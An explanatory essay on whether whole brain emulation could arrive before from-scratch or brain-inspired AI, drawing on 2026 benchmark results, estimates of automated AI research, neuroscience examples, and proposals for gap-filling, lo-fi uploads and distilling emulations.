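The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts an AI system into small, game-like environments without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5 percent, according to the revised version of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 30.2 percent for that model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on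 ARC-AGI-3*.

On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with a different harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. This harness included features OpenAI designed to manage the model's record of what had happened so far. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models from different companies. The gap of 37 percentage points came from software around the model, so neither score measures the model's ability alone. One could still defend the higher score, since people also take notes.

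Both scores show that AI systems can now work out many unfamiliar rules for themselves, something almost no system could do on this test in March. They don't show that a system can do most human work, and the foundation says it isn't claiming Astra has general intelligence. High scores also lose their meaning quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release, and that test questions leak into training data.

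AI companies also publish estimates of how much of their own research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic had earlier said in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. That share is easier to count but less informative, because writing code is only part of research. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". The system can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still choose what to research.

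These numbers matter because AI that speeds up AI research could bring human-level AI sooner. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this kind of feedback in 2008. Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s, partly to make itself better at developing tools. The team never became radically more productive, and Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky put more weight on how quickly a project's results feed back into its own ability to improve. That feedback would be much faster and more direct for an AI system that designs its successor than it was for Engelbart's team.

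Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic's 26 percent is about half that threshold, and its measure may be more generous. In an outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that AI is still worse at judging what counts as a good result than at carrying out the steps.

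### Reliability and the doubters

A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of its 16-hour tasks. Few employers would accept that from a person, and the tasks the model can do reliably are much shorter. If it were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of work, its chance of finishing a task of t hours would be 2^(−t/16). It would succeed 90 percent of the time on tasks of about two and a half hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real failures are less regular than this, but a model can clearly have a long horizon and still be unreliable.

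OpenAI's figures show a similar gap. More than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that its research agents completed successfully still needed a person to intervene, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Slow organisations may explain some of that difference, since a company still has to review, test and market whatever its programmers write. Those delays would take time to fix even if the models made no mistakes.

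Some researchers doubt that better reliability would be enough. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He has long argued that text teaches a system too little about how the physical world behaves, and that AI needs to learn a model of the world from richer data such as video. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that current systems lack important abilities, including continual learning. A language model's connection strengths normally stay fixed after training, so it can use notes from yesterday's work but doesn't develop a skill through practice as an employee would. A brain emulation would have the same limitation if its connection strengths couldn't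 change.

The rapid gains of 2026 are a reason to distrust confident claims about what language models can't do, but they don't refute LeCun. A method can keep improving on every available test and still stop short of human level, especially if the tests leave out the abilities it lacks. But his view gives little support to emulation, because the systems he wants to build instead are also from-scratch AI. If he is right, a different kind of engineered system will probably reach human level first.

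### Why a stall in AI would not bring emulation closer

Emulation could have a better chance of coming first if every form of from-scratch AI stopped improving, but researchers would still have to finish the work on scans, cell models and plasticity rules. They might even progress more slowly, because they rely on AI to trace neurons and on chips that manufacturers improve mainly for AI customers.

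Some of the money and talent might move to emulation. But investors who had just lost a lot of money on one attempt at human-level intelligence might be reluctant to fund another, especially one with little to sell until it is nearly complete. The AI systems already built would also stay on the market and limit what employers would pay for an emulated worker.

The stall would also have to last a long time for emulation to come first. Suppose from-scratch AI is 10 years from human level and emulation is 40 years away. If AI research stopped for 15 years and then resumed at its old pace, AI would still arrive 15 years before emulation. Only a stall of more than 30 years would reverse the order, unless emulation research sped up in the meantime.

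## The case that brain research produces brain-inspired AI before an emulation

Emulation researchers have to study the brain to copy it, and AI engineers can use whatever the researchers discover. An engineer who learns how the brain stores a memory or chooses an action could write a program that works the same way, without scanning anyone's brain. For this reason, AISafety.info considers emulation unlikely to arrive before brain-inspired AI. It adapts the comparison with flight, arguing that an inventor in 1900 with a mostly working mechanical bird could have turned it into an aeroplane without finishing the bird.

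The argument depends on two claims. One is that nobody can complete an emulation without understanding how the brain thinks and learns. The other is that anyone with that understanding could build an AI with less work than an emulation would take.

### Why a copy might require understanding

Randal Koene, founder of the emulation foundation Carboncopies (MIRI, *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, 2014), said on the podcast Brain Inspired that in the past he might have stressed how little understanding emulation needs. He now calls this "a bit naïve" because it assumes that researchers collect the right data, convert them correctly into the model's settings and choose the right kind of model.

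Each of those assumptions needs testing. To test a model of a human hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, researchers need to know fairly well how the human hippocampus works. Only then can they check whether the model matches a particular person's. But Koene thinks they don't need to understand everything about that person, because the scan can supply the individual details.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, takes Koene to mean that people will understand those algorithms before they can emulate a brain. Byrnes agrees and adds that this understanding will be enough to build AI. Koene claims less than that. A researcher might know enough about the hippocampus to reject a bad model but not enough to write a good one. Byrnes also has a separate reason for his conclusion. He thinks emulation is much harder than building an AI on the brain's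 principles.

In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Byrnes describes two programs that might run an emulated person. One is an enormous list of neurons, with the measured properties and connections of each, which modellers could compile without knowing what any neuron is for. The other resembles the code of a complicated machine-learning project, with readable learning algorithms and quantities with names such as "value function". A scan of the person's brain supplies the algorithms' starting numbers, which hold the person's experience, beliefs and desires.

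Byrnes is pessimistic about the list and more hopeful about the readable program. But engineers could also run that program without numbers from anyone's brain and train it from scratch, as they do other AI systems. They could do this as soon as they had the algorithms, whereas copying a particular brain would also require scanning it.

Byrnes expects emulation to arrive at best at about the same time as brain-inspired AI, even if a complete human connectome were already in storage when the algorithms became known. He gives several reasons why it could take years longer. The algorithms might run best on a chip in a form quite unlike the brain's, and translating a person's memories into that form might lose information. Engineers building an AI could replace any brain function they didn't understand with an artificial component, but that wouldn't be acceptable in a copy of a person. The scan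 might lack data that turned out to matter. An adult brain has also adapted to its own body and might cope badly with a simulated one.

### Byrnes's examples from biology

Byrnes uses eight examples to argue that a model assembled from measured parts would go wrong, and that its makers wouldn't know why. The most detailed example is about breastfeeding. While young animals suckle, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that regulates the body, fire together every few minutes. Each burst releases a pulse of the hormone oxytocin, which makes the milk flow.

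The neuroscientist Gareth Leng and others spent decades working out how these cells coordinate, since neither synapses nor electrical junctions link them. In the model Leng published in 2008, the cells release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. The chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue to other cells. A map of synapses would not show this link. But someone who only wanted to reproduce the behaviour could simply specify that the cells release a pulse of oxytocin every few minutes during suckling.

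Some molecular processes last for hours, and a modeller who measured only how neurons respond to the last few seconds of input would miss them. For example, an animal that feels sick a few hours after eating something new learns to avoid that food, but it doesn't learn this if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Researchers have found two processes that seem to explain this timing. Both start 15 to 30 minutes after the new taste, and one ends after about three hours and the other after about eight. Byrnes suspects that a similar process makes it easier for people to recall an idea they were considering three hours ago, which would matter for an emulated scientist.

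Other examples involve the variety of the brain's parts. Some receptors let ions into a neuron, which is easy to model. Others start a chain of chemical reactions that can change almost anything about the cell, including its plasticity rules, over almost any length of time. In the thalamus, some synapses join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends signals out through its dendrites. Neurons can also store information by changing which genes are active, though Byrnes doubts this is the main way people learn.

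This variety weakens one reason to prefer copying the brain. If the brain had few kinds of parts but a huge number of different circuits, measuring the parts would be less work than working out the circuits. Byrnes suspects that the number of kinds of parts and the number of different circuits are similar. He thinks the brain can have at most hundreds or low thousands of functional components, because about 20,000 protein-coding genes have to specify them and build the rest of the body.

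The examples are better evidence that copying is hard than that understanding is easy. Leng and his colleagues knew what behaviour their model had to reproduce, but they could observe it without a theory of how the brain learns. Emulation researchers can also record what circuits do, and Zanichelli and colleagues plan to do so. Some of the examples involve functions that an emulated lawyer could do without, such as milk release. But Byrnes is right that modellers can't safely leave out a detail until they have some idea what it does.

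### Partial emulations and AI companies

According to Eth, Bostrom argues that technological progress towards emulation will often also be progress towards brain-inspired AI, the type Bostrom fears most. People who funded emulation because it seemed safe might therefore get brain-inspired AI instead. Bostrom concluded that promoting from-scratch AI might be better, even for someone who thought emulation was safer.

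Participants at a workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, also made a collective best guess that humanity should not accelerate emulation. They reached this view because they thought a push for emulation would, if anything, bring superhuman AI sooner.

Eth accepts Bostrom's general rule but argues for an exception. Because emulation needs more detail than brain-inspired AI does, a tool that supplies detail should help emulation more. His candidate is the nanoscale probe, which could record activity inside living brain tissue at a resolution finer than a single cell. The exception is doubtful, because Eth also expects such probes to reveal the architecture and function of neural circuits, which an engineer looking for concepts to use in brain-inspired AI would want to know.

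The 2026 EA Forum essay that calls emulation research net harmful extends the worry to every unfinished emulation. It uses the term "partial brain emulation" for anything that reproduces some of what makes human brains so capable, which could include an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron. A whole emulation needs many such pieces, covering different cells, regions and timescales. Researchers will probably improve each one gradually, so they will have working pieces long before the emulation is finished. AI companies can combine these with their own components, whereas an emulation needs nearly every piece to be faithful.

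According to the essay, one company, Flourish, is already looking for such pieces. It reportedly has $500 million in funding, and one of its neuroscientists has spoken of collecting brain data to help discover "the core algorithm". A secret project might avoid helping such companies by publishing nothing until it had a complete emulation. The author thinks secrecy would be hard to sustain, because staff change jobs and rivals can benefit just from learning that something is possible.

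Some pieces of brain research may not be useful to an AI company. A reader of the 2011 workshop's report objected that building a mind from simulated neurons could be about as hard as building one from transistors. Another reader replied that neurons evolved to produce intelligence, that the brain shows one way to arrange them, and that researchers should be able to simulate its simpler subsystems before the whole brain.

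The essay also assumes that research can't get far towards emulation without producing something powerful. But a laboratory could map an entire brain and discover very little about how it learns. Byrnes argues that a map of the connections in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, mostly records what the person has learned and gives only indirect information about the learning procedure. He therefore expects better brain mapping to help AI engineers only slightly, and he supports such mapping. The essay's author partly agrees with him.

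Plasticity rules are a more plausible source of spillover. The author thinks an emulation that couldn't learn would be about as useful as a modern language model, which companies already have. A laboratory that worked out how the brain keeps learning would have something those models lack. If laboratories map brains first and solve plasticity later, most of the help to AI companies would come late, when the emulation was also much closer.

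Supporters of emulation sometimes present this borrowing as a benefit. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report on brain emulation, compares emulations to the laboratory tools that let chemists find useful substances in nature. He hopes researchers will use emulations to study how the brain solves computational problems and then apply those solutions elsewhere.

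### Copying the parts without grasping the whole

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing how a piece of brain tissue responds to signals from knowing why evolution arranged it that way. If they are right, researchers could finish an emulation without learning how to design a mind.

In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Byrnes quotes, Hanson gives a reason to expect the responses to be manageable. He argues that evolution designed the brain to process signals robustly, so the physical quantities that carry those signals should be largely isolated from everything else going on in the cell. He points to artificial ears and eyes, which work even though they reproduce the signals but not the biology behind them.

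Artificial ears are a mixed example because their designers knew what the ear does. Different places along the inner ear respond to different pitches, so an implant can split sound by pitch and stimulate the matching places on the nerve. Nobody has a comparable description of most of the brain. Hanson also allows up to a thousand years for scientists to understand how brain cells process signals, which is long enough for almost any other kind of AI to arrive first.

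Byrnes disputes the comparison between emulating a brain and running software without understanding it. He grants that anyone can run a program that factors large numbers without knowing how it works, but only because engineers know exactly how the processor carries out each instruction. Neuroscientists don't have that knowledge of neurons and synapses, and Byrnes doubts that they can get it by studying the parts alone. Without a theory of the whole circuit, they might never know to measure some subtle process.

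Emulation researchers could try to avoid this problem by measuring far more than they expect to need. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue about one such plan, discusses labelling many kinds of receptor with combinations of fluorescent tags in chemically expanded tissue. If this approach fails, the most likely reason, according to the dialogue, is that the tags can't distinguish enough proteins. Even if they could, the scan would be a snapshot of dead tissue, showing which receptors a neuron had but not how they would affect the cell over the following eight hours.

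### What a map of the fly's motion detector taught

The fly's visual system is a small test of both positions. A single light-sensitive cell can't detect which way an object is moving, because it only registers changes in brightness. To detect direction, a circuit has to compare neighbouring points at slightly different times.

Biologists have two main models of how a neural circuit makes a cell respond mainly to movement in one direction. In the first, based on work on a weevil, the circuit delays the signal from one point and multiplies it by the signal from the next. Movement in the preferred direction makes the two signals coincide and produces a strong response. In the second, based on work on rabbits, a delayed signal suppresses the response to movement in the wrong direction.

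In 2017, researchers published a connectome of a motion-detecting circuit in the fruit fly, including which synapses excite and which inhibit. According to a passage Byrnes quotes from the book *The Idea of the Brain*, the connectome did not settle which model of the circuit was correct. Byrnes says he hasn't checked this account.

The map did narrow the possibilities, since any model now had to fit the known connections and their signs. But wiring alone doesn't show how long each signal takes or how the receiving cell combines its inputs, which researchers need to know to choose between the models. They had obtained data that an emulation would need, but not a settled algorithm, which counts against the idea that every step towards emulation gives AI engineers something to use.

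The case doesn't show that copying works without understanding. An emulator wouldn't have to decide which model was right, but would still need the correct delays and responses. Researchers can at least check an emulated motion detector, because they know what the circuit is for. A later fly model used that knowledge by combining the measured wiring with training on a visual task.

The book gives a similar account of a circuit of about thirty neurons that controls rhythmic movements in the lobster's stomach. Researchers have known its wiring for decades, and have recorded from its cells and modelled them extensively, but they still can't fully explain how it works. The same neuron can behave very differently in different animals, and its composition can change over time. A modeller who combined measurements of one lobster's neurons with a perfect map of another's wiring could still get the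 wrong behaviour.

### How much brain research speeds up AI

Neuroscience has had at least two clear influences on AI. The first was the idea of a neural network. In 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a network of simplified neurons that learned by adjusting the strengths of its connections. Today's language models still learn this way, though gradient descent now calculates the changes.

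The other influence was on convolutional networks, which engineers developed to recognise images. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge in one small part of the view, and others that respond to the same kind of edge over a wider area. Engineers took the general principle and built networks whose early layers detect small features and whose later layers combine them. They changed it to suit their computers by using the same connection strengths at every position in the image, which is biologically implausible.

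These are the only strong influences the 2026 memo finds among 20 major advances in deep learning. It lists five with a weak connection to neuroscience and 13 with none, including the transformer, the design behind large language models. Ideas have also passed from AI to neuroscience. AI researchers developed temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns from changes in its own predictions of reward, nearly a decade before neuroscientists found that dopamine neurons behave in a similar way.

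The memo uses this record to estimate how much an extra $100 million for emulation would speed up AI. Suppose human-level AI is T years away, neuroscience accounts for a fraction F of progress towards it, and the world spends S dollars a year on neuroscience relevant to computation. Neuroscience then contributes F × T years of progress, and the extra money is a fraction $100 million/(S × T) of the relevant spending over that time. Multiplying the two gives

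acceleration in years = F × $100 million/S.

The waiting time T cancels out. A longer wait gives neuroscience more time to contribute, but it also makes $100 million a smaller part of the total.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of a year's relevant spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| AI arrives sooner by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

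The memo's table labels its last row as days per year of waiting, but the derivation shows that the figures are total days. Its author produced the estimate with help from Anthropic's Claude and describes it as rough. The spending figure is especially uncertain. The table assumes $1 billion to $2 billion a year, while other passages in the memo give $0.5 billion for basic neuroscience and $2 billion to $4 billion for the part relevant to computation. The effect stays small across that whole range, with a central estimate of about a quarter of a day to two days.

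An average of about a day could still hide a small chance of a large effect. The memo therefore considers a 20 percent chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing insight and brings AI forward by five years. This averages one year gained per decade, the same as the 10 percent share in the table's high case. If $100 million paid for a tenth of one year's relevant research, it would have about a 1 in 500 chance of producing the five-year jump. Someone who fears an early arrival of AI might reasonably care more about that chance than about the average.

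The estimate also assumes that money for emulation helps AI only as much as other relevant neuroscience spending does. The EA Forum essay disputes this for any project with a real chance of success, because such a project would be looking for the mechanisms that make brains intelligent. The essay accepts that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, but attributes this to how little progress brain emulation has made. If that is right, the historical record is weak evidence of what would happen near the end of a successful project.

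A complete emulation would also cost far more than $100 million. At the memo's central rate, $10 billion would bring AI forward by about 11 weeks. That figure is only a rough guide because $10 billion is several times what the memo assumes the world spends each year on relevant neuroscience.

A small speed-up doesn't mean that emulation will come first. If human-level AI arrives within the next decade or so, the estimate suggests that emulation research will have contributed little to it, and that from-scratch AI will have arrived before both brain-based routes. Brain-inspired AI is more likely to come first if from-scratch methods stall and neuroscientists have decades to work on the brain's algorithms. The memo's 3 percent would then probably be much too low, because it reflects a period when AI advanced quickly with little help from neuroscience.

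## How the two technologies could combine

An AI system that borrows an idea from the brain contains no copied brain. Other proposals combine the two technologies more closely. Researchers could build a crude emulation from wiring and simplified neurons, then use machine learning to fill in the gaps. They could train a model on a person's behaviour and brain activity and skip most of the scan. They could finish an emulation and then compress it or add engineered parts. They could also wait for human-level AI and have it build the emulations.

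### Filling the gaps in a crude emulation

A scan can show that two neurons share a synapse without showing how strongly the synapse passes on signals. Modellers could treat each unknown strength as an adjustable number and fit it to recordings from the living brain, much as developers train an AI model.

Suppose a scan shows that neurons A and B both connect to neuron C, and that C's firing rate is a weighted sum of theirs:

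C = w₁ × A + w₂ × B.

The wiring gives the form of this equation but not the two strengths, w₁ and w₂. The modellers start by guessing 0.5 for both. In one recording, A and B each fire 10 times a second and C fires 8 times. The model predicts 10 for C, so they lower both strengths a little at a time until the prediction is right, which happens at 0.4 and 0.4. But 0.7 and 0.1 would match this recording equally well. In a second recording, A fires 10 times a second, B is silent and C fires 6 times. Since only A is firing, w₁ must be 0.6, and the first recording then requires w₂ to be 0.2. With both strengths at 0.4, the model would have predicted only 4 for C in the second recording.

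A human neuron has about 2,000 synapses on average. Even if a neuron only added up its inputs, modelling it from recordings would require at least 2,000 moments in which those inputs varied independently. Neurons often fire in groups, so a long recording may contain few such moments. Real neurons also do more than add, and nobody can record every neuron in a human brain.

Modellers could avoid recording the whole brain if they learned how a synapse's appearance relates to its strength. They would measure both in small samples of tissue, train a model to predict strength from an image, and apply it to a brain they had only scanned. David Dalrymple, then at Oxford University, outlined a similar plan in May 2023 at a Foresight Institute workshop on whether researchers could speed up emulation. According to the institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), he suggested that AI could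 fill in a model's parameters from images of dead tissue. Researchers would check the results in slices of human brain and in organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells.

Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain preservation company, was more ambitious. He thought transformers could learn the structural language of the brain. He also wanted every step from image to behaviour to be differentiable, so that gradient descent could use errors in the model's behaviour to correct early steps, such as estimating a synapse's strength. McIntyre suggested a human upload might be possible within five years, after a scan costing less than $100 million. The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition puts the scan at about forty times that price and reports that nobody has completed even a mouse connectome.

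Other participants proposed testing gap-filling on artificial neural networks first. Researchers would take a trained network, delete or blur some of its connection strengths as an imperfect scan might, and try to restore its abilities. Because they would know the original strengths, they could measure how well the repair worked. The group expected this to take an imaging researcher and a machine-learning engineer from one month to somewhat more than six months.

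A related project, the Neural Pretty-Printer, would convert an artificial network into detailed model neurons and draw them as they might look under a microscope. Researchers could then try to recover the working network from the picture. Foresight Institute lists a budget of $750,000 for six months. If gap-filling failed in these tests, it would probably fail on a brain too. Success would be less informative, because an artificial network lacks the biological details that modellers might not know to include when emulating a brain.

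Fitting a model that leaves out some of the biology can produce errors in the parts it includes. At the workshop, Barry Bentley reported that in the roundworm *C. elegans*, synapses connect only about 1 percent of the pairs of neurons whose activity is correlated. Many of the other pairs may share an input or influence each other through a third neuron, so the figure doesn't mean that 99 percent of signalling bypasses synapses. But some signals travel as chemicals that spread between cells. If a model has only synapses to adjust, the fitting procedure will give them the wrong strengths to reproduce the effects of those chemicals. The resulting model may match every recording and still respond wrongly when the chemistry changes, for example during stress.

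A flexible enough learned component can hide that the brain model is the wrong one. *The digital sphinx* describes a trained network that lets a model of a worm's nervous system make a simulated fly walk.

Learned or engineered components could also replace whole brain regions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik discusses the theory that the cortex uses one basic learning algorithm, unlike more specialised structures such as the amygdala, which processes fear, and the basal ganglia, which help people learn from reward. He thinks it is unclear how essential these specialised structures are or how easily artificial components could replace them. If replacing them is easy, a laboratory could emulate only the cortex and attach an engineered reward system, creating a mind that might reason like the donor but want different things.

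Tomasik also imagines people handing control of society to some combination of uploads and AI built from scratch. This would divide power between separate minds without requiring a hybrid.

Roman Bauer of the University of Surrey proposed a way to turn a generic emulation into an individual one. He would simulate how a brain grows from a single cell, use the result as a standard blueprint, and fine-tune it with a person's data, such as an EEG. Each electrode in an EEG sits on the scalp and records the combined electrical activity of a huge number of neurons. An EEG might therefore help set general features such as the brain's rhythms, but it couldn't supply the person's memories.

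Gap-filling is the combination that gives emulation the best chance of arriving early, because it could save decades of work on cell biology. But it requires the missing detail to leave a clear enough trace in the data. It also requires plasticity rules, and a few minutes of recording contain little evidence of changes that take hours or days. Better machine learning would help with both problems, but it would also bring from-scratch AI closer.

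### Learning from behaviour and recordings

"Lo-fi" emulation depends even more on learning. Its supporters want to reproduce an animal or a person mainly from outside observation, with much less biological measurement. Foresight Institute's *Workshop Presentation Group 4* describes a plan for Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads and names the AI researcher Jacob Cannell, the writer Gwern Branwen and the philosopher Robert Long among the people interested in pursuing it.

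The researchers would record a mouse on video and audio throughout its life, then train an artificial neural network to make a virtual mouse behave like the real one. Rather than start from a blank network, they would look for a general architecture and limits on its wiring that suit a mouse's brain. They would test the finished model by comparing it with the mouse, by then about two years old, on new tasks. After these tests, they would scan the mouse's connectome, which destroys the brain, to check that the model was equivalent to the animal.

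The plan therefore still requires scanning, so its budget of about $10 million looks too low. At the lowest price in the 2026 memo, that would barely cover the 20 electron microscopes needed for a four-year scan. The group considered scanning only selected parts at high resolution.

In *Lo-fi Approaches for Uploading*, Catalin Mitelut proposes building lo-fi emulations from detailed records of natural behaviour and recordings from the brain, and he wants to find the minimum neural data they need. He has spent several years at New York University developing ways to record rodents' behaviour for weeks at a time. He also proposes a Turing test to judge whether an emulation reproduces an animal's natural behaviour accurately enough. This test is practical because nobody has to look inside the emulation, but for the same reason it can't show whether the emulation works as the animal's brain does.

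A version for people could use non-invasive recordings. *WBE and DRL*, an essay on Branwen's website, presents this as a middle way between emulation and ordinary deep learning, and credits an online commenter with drawing attention to it. Researchers would measure people's brain activity with an EEG or with fMRI, which tracks blood flow, while they read or solved problems. They would then train a network to predict both this activity and the correct answers. The extra data might lead the network to represent the world more as the brain does, so that it learned more from each example.

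This could produce a capable AI without capturing anyone in particular. Copying a specific person this way would face a severe shortage of data. If a person's words and movements reveal 100 bits of information a second, which is a generous guess, 50 years of 16-hour days would yield about 10¹¹ bits. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the information in a human brain's wiring at 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits, more than 100,000 times as much.

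The comparison exaggerates the gap, because people's brains have much in common and some of the wiring may make no difference to thought. But behavioural data can't reveal a memory that never affects what someone does while being recorded. Brain recordings would help only a little, because the best fMRI can't resolve anything smaller than about a tenth of a millimetre, and two-photon microscopy can pick out single cells only to a depth of about one millimetre.

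A network trained only on behaviour is a simulation, not an emulation, by the standard that Zanichelli and colleagues share with Sandberg and Bostrom, because nothing in its training makes its internal causal processes resemble the brain's. In *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, published by MIT's McGovern Institute for brain research, the institute's researcher Liang uses another name, "digital descendant", for a model that closely imitates a person.

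A network trained on brain recordings as well is harder to classify. Even if one part of it reproduces activity recorded from a mouse's hippocampus, it might do so through a different mechanism. To find out, researchers could temporarily silence the hippocampus in the living mouse, switch off the matching part of the network, and check whether both lost the same abilities, such as finding the way through a familiar maze. If the network passed many such tests, it could reasonably be called an emulation at the level of brain regions, but not at the level of neurons, where most participants in the 2007 Oxford workshop thought the necessary detail lay.

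### Compressing or improving a finished emulation

AI companies often train a small, cheap model to imitate a large, expensive one. This is called distillation, and the two models are called the student and the teacher. A laboratory with a working emulation could use it as the teacher.

The possible savings are large. Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate in 2020 was that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. According to the 2026 memo, a biophysical emulation needs about a thousand times more. If the price fell in proportion to the computation, an emulation that cost $40,000 an hour to run would cost $40 an hour, well below the $200 that the memo assumes for an experienced professional.

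The price might fall much less than that. The memo's estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips for one emulation comes mainly from the memory needed to store the state of every synapse, so a student would be cheap only if it also needed far less memory. Carlsmith's figure may also be too low, and even if it is right, there may be no method for reaching it.

An emulation would be an unusually good source of training data for AI, because researchers could record every spike, save the emulation's state and replay the same moment with a different input. If the brain divides cleanly into regions, they could record the signals entering and leaving one region and train a small neural network to predict the outgoing signals from the incoming ones. They would then replace the region with this network, check that the emulation still behaved as before, and move on to the next region.

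The brain's 86 billion neurons fire about once a second, so researchers would have tens of billions of spikes to learn from every second. If the brain regions were too entangled to separate and researchers had to learn from behaviour alone, they would have only a few spoken words a second and some movements.

The memo's guess is that distilling the next few seconds of a person's behaviour into a student model wouldn't cost much compared with creating the emulation. Most long-term changes at synapses take longer than that, so the student model only has to learn how a nearly fixed system responds. Researchers can also get varied examples quickly by saving the emulation's state at many moments and starting a short run from each.

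Years of behaviour are harder to distil because the person changes. Suppose an emulated man loses a friend through a careless remark and becomes more guarded over the following year. To imitate him, the student has to learn how an experience alters his later memories, habits and choices. Researchers can't replace that year with unrelated clips, because each day depends on the days before it. Running ten years of his life at five times human speed would take two years. At $40,000 an hour, that would cost about $700 million and provide only one example of how his life might go.

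Errors would also build up. If the student makes a remark that the man wouldn't have made, it remembers making it and the people around it react, so it soon meets situations that never occurred in the teacher's runs. Developers of simpler imitation systems can ask the teacher what it would have done in the student's place, but the emulated man couldn't give a fair answer unless he had also lived through the student's history. The memo also raises the moral objection that producing the training data could mean putting an emulated person through years of experience.

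Engineers could try to make an emulation better rather than cheaper. The opening post of the online discussion *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* predicts that they would do so almost immediately. An employer who owned an emulation would want it to concentrate on its work and have fast connections to other software, and might also prefer a worker without personhood, to whom nobody owed anything. Engineers could make any simulated neuron fire at will, change the number of receptors on its surface, and repeat an experiment thousands of times. On this view, altered emulations would soon replace whole ones, and Hanson's economy of emulated people would never exist.

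But engineers who can change any neuron may not know which changes would make the mind better. People can recover from losing a small part of the brain, but the discussion acknowledges that nobody has added tissue to a working brain. The 2026 memo notes that drugs and small genetic differences already alter personality and thought, and that making someone much more intelligent would be a far larger intervention.

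The Lifeboat Foundation's *How Could WBE+AGI be Easier than AGI Alone?* similarly notes that anyone who copies a brain without understanding it, which it calls "blind replication", can't predict what a modification will do. It proposes that an emulated person learn by trial and error, copying himself, altering the copy and studying the result. At $40,000 an hour this would be expensive, and a failed experiment could leave a damaged person.

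The same essay proposes that an emulated person could build from-scratch AI sooner than biological researchers could. It assumes that emulations would think a million times faster than people, because electronic signals travel that much faster than the brain's. At that speed, a week's head start would amount to thousands of years of work.

If emulation did come first, it would be unlikely to produce human-level AI within days. At the memo's top speed, five times that of a human, an emulation with a week's head start could do five weeks of human work. Running many copies would help, but by the memo's figures, 1 percent of the AI chips projected to exist at the end of 2027 could run only about 50 emulations.

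### Waiting for AI to build the emulations

If human-level AI arrives first, it could do much of the remaining work on emulation. The 2026 memo estimates how long that work would take, assuming that AI has made the purely digital work fast and that someone spends about $10 billion on equipment.

| Step | Shortest time | Longer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the plasticity rules | 3 months | 12 months |
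| Validate the method on mice | 2 months | 4 months |
| Scan a human brain | 2 months | 4 months |
| Total | 7 months | 20 months |

Each step largely depends on the one before, so the total delay is the sum of the steps. The memo gives the shortest possible delay as roughly six months, slightly less than the sum of its own figures, and suggests that more than a year is realistic. Its opening summary puts emulation several years after human-level AI. The step-by-step figures leave little time for failures, which may explain the difference.

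To work out the plasticity rules, researchers need to know how a neuron of a given type changes after receiving particular inputs. They would grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, preserve them at chosen moments and measure their molecules. AI could choose the most informative experiments and analyse the results, but the neurons would still need one to three months to mature. In the best case, researchers would need one batch to derive the rules and another to check them, which would take three to six months. Three or four batches would take six to twelve months.

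The number of measurements is unknown. By the memo's estimate, a million would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

Simulating the molecules inside a synapse could replace most of these experiments, but current methods are far too slow. One simulation followed about 1,000 molecules in a single dendritic spine, a tiny bump on a neuron that receives signals. It took about 2,400 processor-core hours to simulate ten seconds of activity, whereas some plasticity takes hours.

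A simulated measurement costs between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much as a real one, but it gives more information because researchers can follow it from start to finish. AI could improve the simulation methods in a way that it can't improve the growth of living cells. According to the memo, researchers will probably still need at least one batch of real neurons to check the simulated rules.

Next, researchers would scan at least one mouse brain, run the emulation and compare its behaviour with the mouse's. If the scan had missed an important molecule, they would have to start again with another mouse, no matter how quickly AI found the problem.

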